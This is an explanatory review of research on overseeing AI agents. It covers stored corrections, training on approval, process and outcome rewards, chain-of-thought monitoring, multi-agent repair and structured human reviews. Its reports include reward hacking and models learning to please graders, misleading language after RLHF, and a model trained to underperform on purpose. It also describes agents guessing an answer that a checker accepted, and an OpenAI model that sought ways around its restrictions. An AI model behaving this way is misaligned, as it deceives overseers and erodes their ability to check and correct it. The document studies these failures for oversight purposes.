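Stronger models had trouble too. When agents managed their own memory for 400 steps, GPT-5.5 finished at 68% accuracy, compared with 78% without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished at 48%, above its 40% without memory but below its peak of 58%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 50 puzzles, in which case a 10-point difference would be only five puzzles.

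### Stale and conflicting corrections

A correction can also become wrong when circumstances change. If the project replaces its test program, a note with the old command is out of date, and nobody may think to tell the agent. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later event invalidates an earlier memory without directly contradicting it. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and had difficulty recognizing that one change should also invalidate related memories. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that when one becomes outdated, the system can mark those that depend on it as doubtful.

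The practical harm from this is less clear. *When Does Memory Help?* planted stale entries in several kinds of memory, and after correction for multiple tests, the harm remained significant in only one kind. In its pilot, contradictory entries had small effects that were indistinguishable from chance.

Users also contradict themselves, sometimes on purpose. "Skip the tests this time" is an exception, while "from now on, run only the quick tests" replaces the old rule. Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 16 real corrections that it had to reconcile with existing rules. It chose the right kind of update in 15 and also identified the right rule to change in 13.

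As a user adds corrections, each earlier one becomes a little less likely to reach the agent, even if none of them conflict. With 47 rules stored, the system selected 93.3% of those that applied to a task, and with 497 it selected 80.0%. The share of selected rules that were relevant also fell, from 84.8% to 70.2%.

### Replacing or retraining the model

Companies replace their models every few months, but corrections stored as text can still help the new model. Tablan and colleagues froze the memories that Mistral and Sonnet had built from correct actions and let each model read the other's. Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's memory, compared with 6.4% with no memory and 17.0% on average while building its own. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's memory, a gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 11.9), though it had reached 39.7% with its own.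 The models received no new feedback during this test, but they had built the memories on the same tasks.

The new model can still misuse or damage the memory it inherits. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model did worse with another's memory than with none, apparently because the notes reflected the first model's habits as well as knowledge of the task. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a memory and then let a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, keep updating it. The memory became less useful to all three models they tested. A company that switches to a cheaper model could avoid this damage by letting it read the old notes but not rewrite them.

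Corrections trained into a model's weights are harder to move to a new model, which has to learn them again. The same model can also lose them when it is trained on something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Tablan and colleagues give this risk as one reason not to update the weights, along with the cost of training and the need for a new safety evaluation after every update. None of these experiments trained a model on corrections and then trained it further, so we can't estimate from them how often an agent would stop running its tests after an update.

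## Can repeated critique teach agents to satisfy the overseer instead of working better?

Repeated critique can teach agents to satisfy the overseer if it is used to train them and nobody checks the results independently. In one experiment, a model trained on evaluators' ratings got the top mark on more than 80% of its answers, but it also used misleading language more often than before. Feedback that an agent receives but isn't trained on carries less of this risk because it doesn't change the model's weights.

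### How approval can rise while the work does not

Suppose a company reviews its coding agent's work every day and trains the agent on the verdicts. The argument that this could go wrong has four steps:

1. The reviewer sees only part of the process. He reads the agent's report and skims the code, but he doesn't run everything himself.
2. His verdict rewards what he sees. A confident report may win his approval whether or not the bug is gone.
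3. Training makes whatever won approval more common, and it does so over many rounds.
4. Approval can therefore rise while the work stays the same or gets worse.

The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. In an invented example, 90% of its reports at first admit what it didn't test, and 10% claim that everything works. The reviewer approves 60% of the candid reports and 80% of the confident ones. The fix is correct in 60% of the candid cases but only 50% of the confident ones. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of report by its approval rate, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, the odds of a confident report after n rounds are

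(10 ÷ 90) × (80 ÷ 60)^n

After ten rounds, about two thirds of the reports are confident. The reviewer approves 73% of the work, up from 62%, but the share of correct fixes has fallen from 59% to 53%. A manager who tracked only approval would think the agent was improving.

Real training is more complicated, but reinforcement learning involves the same kind of selection. A program scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Raters' preferences can be one such pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how these preferences can tilt the reward, and with it the model's behaviour, towards uncritical agreement.

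With independent checking, the reward no longer depends on how the work looks. Suppose the company rewards only fixes that pass tests the agent can't edit, and that these tests catch every wrong fix. Candid reports now earn a reward 60% of the time and confident ones 50%, so the share of confident reports falls from 10% to under 2% over ten rounds. The reviewer still sees only part of the process, but training still selects for whatever earns the reward, which is now correct work.

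Real tests don't catch everything, so an agent may learn to pass them without fixing the bug, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can use an automated monitor to penalise cheating, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the penalty can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they remove after training. This worked in their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors.

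### Rewarding each step or only the answer

If problems arise because the reviewer sees too little, an obvious remedy is to review more of the process. Process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 did much of the early work on process supervision. Lightman's group showed that it could be highly effective in mathematics, and developers have since tried it on longer tasks.

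Process supervision resembles the process feedback that observers give to teams, but it consists of numerical scores used by a training algorithm. A team member can argue with a critique they think is mistaken, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to increase the reward even if the scores are wrong.

Developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one formula for the reward at step t:

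r_t = log q(step t is correct, given the problem and the steps so far)

Here q is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the third drops a minus sign. If the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −2.30, so nearly all the penalty falls on the mistake. Outcome supervision would mark the whole solution wrong and penalize the two good steps as well. The algorithm could still learn which steps tend to help, but it would need more attempts.

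The main argument for process supervision is that it locates errors, which matters most in long tasks, where one bad step can spoil hours of work. It can also reward sound methods. A student whose two errors cancel out gets full marks if the teacher reads only the answer, and a coding agent that deletes a failing test may pass the tests that remain. Someone who scores the steps can penalise both. Sometimes only the steps can be scored, as with a research plan whose results will take months. According to *VeriGate* (2026), several kinds of process reward model have made learning more efficient and improved credit assignment, the ability to tell which steps deserve the reward.

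The main objection to it is that q is only an estimate. If the scorer gives an invalid step 0.95 because it looks plausible, training will reinforce that step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model rewarded this way may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that these scorers are more prone to favour long answers, which would reward padding. Good scorers are also expensive to build, because people or programs must label individual steps. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work showing that poor labels can distort conclusions about how well a model reasons.

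The survey rates outcome reward models as the hardest to game because they rely on checking against the truth. That is a good reason to use them for mathematics problems with known answers, but it doesn't apply to every outcome reward. A manager who rates a finished report is also judging an outcome, and persuasive writing may sway the rating. Checking the work against the truth seems to matter more than whether the reward is for steps or results.

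| What earns the reward | Example for a coding agent | How the reward could rise without better work |
|---|---|---|
| A result that someone judges | A reviewer rates the final report | The reports become more convincing |
| A result that a program checks | The fix passes hidden tests | The agent satisfies the tests but leaves faults they don't cover |
| Steps that someone judges | A reviewer rates each step of the plan | The steps look sensible but achieve little |
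| Steps that a program checks | The log shows that the agent reproduced the bug | The agent completes the listed steps but not the task |

Agents that operate phone apps can exploit a scorer's biases and collect process rewards without getting closer to the goal. To prevent this, *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) proposes rewarding milestones that can be verified objectively. A developer can also combine step scores with a check of the final answer, though the two may conflict and are hard to balance.

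### What happened when approval was the reward

Many companies train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answer that raters prefer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after this training. The researchers counted how many answers received the maximum rating of 5 from evaluators and measured four kinds of misleading language: weasel words, empty rhetoric, unsupported claims, and paltering, which means giving a false impression with true statements.

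After training, more than 80% of answers got the top rating. The paper calls this a 48% increase, so the starting share was about 54% if the increase is relative, or about 32% if it is in percentage points. All four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, the increases were smaller: about 9.8% for weasel words, 6.1% for empty rhetoric, 4.2% for unsupported claims and 4.1% for paltering.

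This is good evidence that training can raise approval while making answers less honest. It is weaker evidence about correctness, since an answer full of weasel words can still be right.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes an experiment with AI supervisors that did measure correctness. Researchers trained a model to underperform deliberately, then tried to undo this using weaker models as supervisors. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward rose but accuracy didn't, and nearly all runs on olympiad mathematics brought no real gain. The model recovered 88% to 99% of its full performance when it learned to imitate the weak supervisor's answers before reinforcement learning. Imitating ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%. Training with a weak overseer can therefore bring real improvement, and a few reliable answers can help a great deal.

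### Do models learn what the grader wants?

A model could learn to write convincing reports without any notion of who reads them. It could also learn to work out what its grader (the person or program that scores it) rewards, and do that. The second is more worrying because its behaviour would change whenever its beliefs about the grader changed.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a reinforcement learning run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then calculated

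grader gap = how often the first copy used the style − how often the second copy used it

If the first copy used the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Using two opposed authorities matters because if a model reads only that graders like a style, it may assume users like it too.

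The grader gap tended to grow over the training run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more than the early version's did.

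The measure also gave the results researchers expected for models trained to reward-hack. In one open model, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points after this training. The gap changed much less in a second model, but its training to reward-hack had also been less successful.

This supports the claim that repeated reward can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it doesn't show that the model's work got worse. The versions of o3 came from one run without safety training, so the size of the effect in released models is unknown. Independent checking might not prevent this sensitivity. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks reward could behave well under a perfect grader and still behave differently when nobody is grading it.

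### Why developers hesitate to grade written reasoning

Reasoning models usually write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model plans to make a test pass without fixing the bug, it may write that plan in its chain of thought but leave it out of its report. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

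Developers could also reward the reasoning text, which would be a form of process supervision. They hesitate because penalizing an agent for writing "I'll cheat" may stop it from writing the sentence without stopping the cheating. The reasoning would then look better, but the overseer would learn less from it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that this source of evidence may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

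In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under its guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, provided its findings don't affect the reward. The guidelines also recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. This is reasonable, but a penalty works only on attempts that someone detects, so it carries the risk that Hu, Ward and colleagues describe.

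Companies have broken this rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of its Mythos model's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had affected two earlier models. OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

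OpenAI concluded that these accidents had probably done little damage. Showing graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' reasoning remained about as useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and its author estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern. But the evidence could miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model might still learn to leave such goals out over a very large training run. Those would be 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip). The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

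Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough either. According to the review, rewarding only a model's outputs can still change its reasoning, and a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning from an older model whose outputs it trains on.

OpenAI has since become more openly pessimistic about monitoring models' reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Better base models and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.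 A week later, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one.

A result in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar, et al., 2026) suggests that a ban on all training of written reasoning would be too broad. The researchers rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, which roughly means that reading it makes the output easier to predict. No monitor judges whether the reasoning looks acceptable, so the model has none to please. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less informative in different ways. Three test models aren't enough to show that it would work in a frontier training run, but the result suggests that the danger lies in rewarding reasoning for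 looking good.

### Feedback that informs and feedback that trains

A comment such as "you didn't run the tests" only gives an agent information, even if a program saves it for later tasks. It also trains the model if the company turns it into a reward and uses that reward to adjust the model's weights.

The danger is greatest when feedback is used to train the model, because training can apply the reviewer's mistakes many thousands of times. Ten comments that the model reads but isn't trained on can't make the model itself more inclined to please the reviewer.

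A model that already seeks approval can still use the comment to find out how to get it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an AI model, still in training, for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This single example shows that information alone can change what a model does, but not how often this happens. The researchers also consider such prompts an unreliable measure because models may distrust them.

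People can also select for approval without training anything. A user may ask for five reports and keep the most convincing one, or a company may save only highly rated work in an agent's persistent memory. Over time, the memory could fill with examples of how to impress the reviewer. None of these experiments tested this, so it remains an inference from the argument about selection. Someone could at least delete those examples, which isn't possible with a habit trained into the weights.

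Rising approval can mislead even when the process doesn't select for approval, as with the Army staffs whose ratings rose without a measured improvement in their work. A user may also not know whether his feedback to an AI agent will only correct the current work or also be used for training. If a company later trains on his conversations, a comment he wrote to fix one report becomes part of the reward for many others.

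## What carries over from human teams to the human oversight of AI agents?

Methods for testing critique carry over from human teams to AI agents almost unchanged, but explanations of why critique helps or harms carry over less well, because many depend on human memory and how people react to criticism.

| Finding about human teams | What it depends on | Do agents meet the condition? | Direct evidence from agents |
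|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with repetition, so a study needs a practice-only group | Scores change between attempts without outside feedback | Yes | Retrying alone produced about half the gain that models made with their best teacher |
| A debrief adds about half a standard deviation to the gain from practice | Members notice different things and can change how they work | Sometimes | Comments on the content of a task beat retrying, but few studies tested comments on how agents work |
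| Feedback can do harm by threatening a person's self-regard | The person cares about his standing | Not established | None |
| Critique helps most when it gives the team a specific change to try | The team would not have found the change alone | Often | Agents followed rules with explicit checks more often than rules stored only as text |
| Skills fade when training stops | Human memory | No, because developers choose what to store | Stored notes lasted, but repeated rewriting made them less useful |
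| Teams lose what they learned when members leave | The knowledge sits with particular people | Partly, when a company changes its model | Notes written by one model helped another |
| Coached teams can look better without doing better | The rater sees only part of the work | Yes | Training on ratings raised approval and made answers more misleading |

The first row applies to groups of agents as much as to battalion staffs. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by groups of agents three times each, with the same settings. The agents failed in 85 of the 162 repeats, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. An overseer who praised a successful run would often have seen the next one fail, like the flight instructors who concluded that praise backfires.

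Criticism can harm people by drawing their attention away from the task and towards themselves. Nobody has established that a language model has any self-regard to threaten, so overseers have less reason to be tactful with an agent. But correction can still harm an agent's work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites research in which models tended to comply with authoritative corrections and, after repeated feedback, retreated to safe, hedged text. An agent may therefore give up a right answer in a situation where an intelligence officer who knew that his critic was wrong might argue. This gives overseers more reason to make sure that a correction is right before they give it to an agent.

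Some developers already require specific advice. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), a model draws lessons from each finished task. Its prompt forbids vague lessons such as "communicate better", and the model has to name the steps or tools to use next time. The advice to "try to do better" that the firefighting students heard would not have met this requirement.

Agents need a different test of retention than people do. An officer forgets a critique over the months even if he does nothing, but an agent's stored note stays the same until something changes or deletes it, so leaving the agent idle for two months would test very little. The critique is at risk while the agent works, as new notes accumulate and the agent rewrites old ones. A retention test should therefore come after a set number of further tasks, with the agent's memory system running as usual.

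Changing the model is like replacing an entire staff at once, except that the new staff can get an exact copy of the old staff's notes. The new model may still respond differently to those notes, so a company that changes models should test again.

### Repairing groups of agents

Developers often divide a task among several agents, which may all be the same model with different instructions. One plans, another does the work, a third checks it, and they send each other messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that such groups often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that some of these failures may be more common among agents because models and people think differently.

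Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work. They attributed 44% of the failures to the system's design, 32% to misalignment between agents and 24% to poor checking of the work. They then tried two repairs on ChatDev, which writes software, and AG2, which they used for mathematics. They rewrote the agents' instructions to keep each agent to its role, and they changed how the agents worked together. These results are reported in *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the research.

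| System and test | Before | Better instructions | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2, GSM-Plus (mathematics) | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (programming) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so ChatDev's two gains there amount to about one problem and three problems. On other programming tasks, ChatDev gained 9.4% from clearer roles and 15.6% from an added check that the program met the user's objective. These repairs are more like reorganising a staff than critiquing it, because the researchers changed the system themselves instead of leaving the agents to work out what to do differently.

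Changing who talks to whom can matter more than changing the model. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studied groups whose communication had faults. Switching to a flat structure recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for switching to a different model. Most of the failures remained after either change. An overseer dealing with lost messages may therefore get more from changing the group's structure than from buying a better model.

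Fixing one fault may not be enough, because a group's failure can have several causes that interact. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows a failure to belong to more than one category. It recommends checking evidence, preserving disagreement between agents, and having people review high-risk work.

### When an inside critic blocks an outside one

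In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that a group's own reviewer can prevent it from getting outside feedback. They had three agents work on olympiad mathematics problems as a planner, an executor and a reviewer. When the reviewer approved an answer, the group submitted it to an outside evaluator that had the correct answer. If the group's answer was wrong, the evaluator marked it wrong and gave a hint. The researchers compared these groups with groups of three agents that had the same access to the evaluator but no assigned roles.

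Groups with and without roles differed in how often they corrected a wrong first answer. With the model gemma-4, groups without roles went on to solve 61% of the problems they had first got wrong, while groups with roles solved 22% of theirs. Having roles did not make the first answer more accurate.

The reviewer seems to have caused much of this gap. Groups with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers to each problem they first got wrong, compared with 3.20 for groups without roles. On 84 of 316 such problems, the groups with roles submitted nothing, so they received no outside feedback. When Yang and colleagues overrode the reviewer and submitted an answer in every round, the share of problems recovered rose from 20% to 61%, with the role instructions unchanged. This was a single run with one model on 400 problems, but the effect is too large to be noise.

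The same experiment provides some of the clearest evidence that outside feedback helps a group of agents. With the evaluator's verdicts and hints, gemma-4 groups without roles went on to solve 61% of the problems they had first got wrong. Without that feedback, they solved only 5%, and in 84.5% of their failures they gave the same answer throughout because they had no sign that it was wrong.

However, the evaluator saw the correct answer when it wrote its hints. Yang and colleagues found the full answer in at most 2.3% of unsuccessful verdicts, but they did not check whether others gave away part of it. The hints also dealt more with the mathematics than with how the agents worked together.

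A human overseer might also prefer the strict reviewer. The evaluator could judge every answer the groups submitted, but a person might not have time to read two and a half times as many submissions. The sensible compromise is probably to keep the reviewer but limit how long it can hold work back.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Luan and colleagues tested whether critique repairs a group's failures better than running the task again. They collected 536 failed runs from three systems of agents, mostly on tasks that involved using websites, and tried six ways to repair each one.

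| What happened after the failure | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The group started again with no comment | 3 | 6.9% |
| The group looked for mistakes in its failed answer, then started again | 3 | 4.3% |
| A critic agent commented on the failed answer, then the group started again | 3 | 3.7% |
| The group resumed from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| The group resumed from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
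| The group resumed from a suspicious step, with an instruction about the problem there | 1 | 20.1% |

Having a critic agent review the group's final answer did no better than a fresh start. It is seldom clear from an answer which of many earlier steps went wrong. The successful method checked each step for signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating an action without making progress, and then returned the group to the step where the trouble appeared, with an instruction that addressed it. This method is close to process feedback, and in one attempt it repaired nearly three times as many failures as starting again did in three attempts.

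Choosing the right step and giving the right instruction may not matter equally, but the experiment changed both together. An automated judge made the diagnosis, so the result doesn't show how well a person would have diagnosed the problems.

Some of the repairs in the other rows were not real. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. One group couldn't get the data from the web pages. After a fresh start, it guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. The two groups that received critique honestly reported that they couldn't determine the rate, and they scored lower for it.

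### Should the critique go to the group or to each agent?

None of these experiments tested group critiques on one set of agents and individual critiques on another, as Hagemann and colleagues did with pairs of students. They can't show which works better, and the nearest evidence is mixed.

In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to diagnose why their own group had failed. The diagnosis was 8.6 percentage points more accurate on average when each agent first assessed its own part. When the agents then shared these assessments, accuracy fell by 12.9 points. Members of a human team pool their accounts in a debrief because each saw something different, but agents may be too quick to adopt each other's mistakes. If so, an overseer should collect their accounts separately. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the diagnosis, not whether the group did better afterwards.

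*EvolveMAS* (2026) compared memory managed for the whole group with memory that each agent managed for itself. The version with group-managed memory and lessons carried over from earlier tasks scored highest on three of four task sets, but the differences were often small. On one set of reasoning problems, all four versions scored between 83% and 85%. Each result came from a single run.

A better test could use the three levels in *Evolve as a Team* (2026), where agents reflect separately on their own work, on their exchanges with another agent and on the whole team. Researchers could switch on one level at a time and give each the same amount of computation. They should also test one agent working alone, because they could otherwise spend months improving a group that a single agent could replace. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research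 in which single agents with the same tools and information often did as well as groups or better, at much lower cost.

Asking agents how well they cooperated may not help much. In one example from *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), agents in a team without a leader rated their team's performance 5 out of 5. One transcript can't show whether the team deserved that score, but identical top marks don't help an overseer identify what to correct.

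### How much can an overseer catch?

Reading an agent's work takes far longer than reading its score. Each expert working for Cemri and colleagues spent more than 20 hours on 150 records that averaged over 15,000 lines. If every expert read every record, that is about 8 minutes per record. If the six experts divided the records, it is about 48 minutes per record, which still means reading five lines a second. The experts must have skimmed, and most people who supervise agents at work will too.

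Careful reviewers also disagree about which step to correct. Three of Luan and colleagues' annotators, all with software experience, independently looked for the earliest step in each failed run where a correction could help. All three chose the same step in 74% of runs, and at least two did in 96%. In about a quarter of the runs, the step corrected would therefore have depended on the reviewer. This could matter a good deal if the choice of step explains much of the difference between the 20% and 4% repair rates.

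A structured review can help people find faults. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted the Army's procedure for one person assessing one agent, a program that played a strategy game. A facilitator first explains the game and the agent's objective. Every few decisions, the assessor predicts what should happen next, watches what happens and tries to explain it. He then sees an explanation of the agent's choice, suggests changes and decides whether he would let the agent make such decisions for him. In two qualitative studies, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts.

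An Army battalion reviews a battle so that it will fight better, whereas here the purpose is for the assessor to learn about the agent, which plays the next game exactly as before. Dodge and colleagues state this openly. Their studies are therefore evidence about overseers and don't show whether critique improves agents.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then tested the process in a randomised experiment (*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, 2022). They asked 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI to look for ten known faults in such a program's reasoning. Everyone saw the same explanations of the program's choices, but only about half used the review process.

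| Average per person | With the review process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the known faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% |

The review process nearly tripled the share of faults found, with an effect size of about 1.1. (The paper says people using the process were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the improvement sound larger.) The process required people to answer the same questions about each part of the explanation before moving on, so it may have worked partly by making them search more thoroughly.

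Even with this help, people missed about three quarters of the faults after spending 10 to 40 minutes on each of two decisions. Most of their reports matched none of the known faults. Some of these may still have been fair criticisms, because the researchers told them that anything they considered a problem counted as one. But a developer who changed the agent in response to all thirteen reports would probably have changed several things that were working.

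Each person in this experiment did a single session, but oversight at work goes on for months. By the hundredth report, a reviewer may skim past an error they would have caught in the first. A run of good reports may also lead them to trust the agent too much and miss a rare failure. An organisation could measure both problems by planting known errors in some of the work and comparing how many of them reviewers catch early on and months later.

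### When the overseer is the one who improves

Most later research still treats the review as a way to teach people about agents. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) looked at how to extend the process to agents in more complex settings. The tool in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) replays a mission from the person's and the agent's viewpoints side by side. The person can also ask a language model about what the agent did, such as why it kept chopping wood when the person already had enough to build the house.

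People who understand an agent better can get better results from it even if the agent hasn't changed. After twenty reviews, an overseer may write clearer requests, avoid tasks that the agent does badly and know which of its claims to check. The agent's success rate will rise, and he may conclude that his corrections have taught it something. But much of the improvement comes from his own skill and will be lost if he moves to another job.

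*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a study design that could help separate these effects. Participants review an agent's finished work and then do a related task, either by writing a new prompt or by reusing a stored workflow. A new prompt depends partly on what the person writing it has learned, while a stored workflow can still be used after that person is no longer involved.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) tested a shortened after-action review with teams of people and robots. All the teams improved, but the three conditions did not differ significantly, so here too the improvement may have come from practice alone.

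### A model that OpenAI paused and then restored

In real deployments, the people responsible for an agent usually change several things at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model sometimes looked for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access and made four kinds of changes:

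- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it. Its earlier controls had mostly judged one action at a time.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

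This was a reasonable response to a dangerous fault, but it can't show which change helped. The extra training may have made the model less likely to misbehave, or the monitor may have caught the same behaviour more often. Users may also have been more careful because they knew about the incidents. The replays mainly tested the monitor, so the result would have looked excellent even if the model hadn't improved, as long as the monitor caught every unwanted action.

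OpenAI also chose to replay situations in which the model had misbehaved, and it notes that the model won't necessarily do the same thing in every replay. Some replays would therefore have gone better even without new safeguards, which is regression to the mean again. Because the replays used old scenarios, they also can't show how well the safeguards handle failures nobody has seen yet. The report of no serious circumvention does come from new work, but it covers only a few weeks of limited use.

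OpenAI could learn more from the same situations by replaying each one many times in a sealed environment, with the old safeguards, with all the new ones, and with each new one switched off in turn. The replays would show how much the monitor adds after the model's extra training, but not whether people respond well to the monitor's warnings. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor's first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, presumably because people start ignoring a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

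### A trial that would measure what human critique adds

A trial with coding agents could answer the main question directly. Thirty experienced programmers would act as overseers. For each of them, the researchers would make three identical copies of an agent with an empty memory and give all three the same 40 tasks. Each copy would attempt every task three times, under one of these conditions:

- **Retry only.** The agent hears nothing about its results.
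- **Outcome feedback.** After each attempt, the agent learns whether it passed a set of hidden tests.
- **Human process feedback.** The agent also receives this verdict, and after the first and second attempts the overseer reads the record of its work and comments on how it worked. He might point out that it never reproduced the bug before trying to fix it, but he doesn't supply the fix.

All the copies would have the same limit on computation. Each would make all three attempts even if the first succeeded, because stopping early would reveal the result. Every copy could save notes after each task. Without those notes, the retry-only agents could not learn from practice, and the comparison would exaggerate what feedback adds.

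Feedback would then stop. With its memory frozen, each copy would attempt 500 new tasks once each, half from the same software projects and half from unfamiliar ones. To test retention, a separate set of copies would first do 200 more tasks without feedback, updating their notes as usual, and then take the same test. Giving the notes to a different model would show whether the improvement carries over to it.

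Because the copies started identical, the feedback-specific gain is how much better the agents with human feedback do than the retry-only agents. Comparing human feedback with outcome feedback would show what the overseer's comments add to a verdict on the outcome.

Each overseer counts as one observation, just as each team did in the human experiments. Suppose the agents solve about half of the new tasks, and the true benefit of critique varies between overseers with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 50 test tasks per copy, thirty overseers would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 7 points. With 500 test tasks per copy, the same number of overseers would give the same chance of detecting a gain of about 4.5 points. Detecting a gain of 2 points, roughly what stored rules added to first deliveries in the coding experiment by Zhou and colleagues, would take about 145 overseers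 even with 500 test tasks. A program can score the test tasks, so it makes sense to use many.

Success on hidden tests should be the main measure, but the researchers should also record how often the agents claim success after failing. People who don't know which agents received critique could rate how the agents worked. The overseers could mark a sample of the final work as acceptable or not, to show whether their approval rises faster than the share of correct fixes.

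To measure the overseers' learning, the researchers would ask each of them to write one page of instructions for a new agent before the trial and another when it ends. A fresh copy of the agent would use each page on the new tasks. If the second page works much better than the first, the overseer has learned something useful. If it works as well as the memory built up over 40 tasks, the company could keep the page and do without the memory.

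The researchers should also record every hour the overseers spend reading and writing. At 20 minutes a review, 80 reviews would take each overseer about 27 hours. If critique raised the success rate on new tasks by 5 percentage points, and each failure would otherwise take a person an hour to fix, the company would need to give the agent about 530 new tasks to save as many hours as one overseer had spent.
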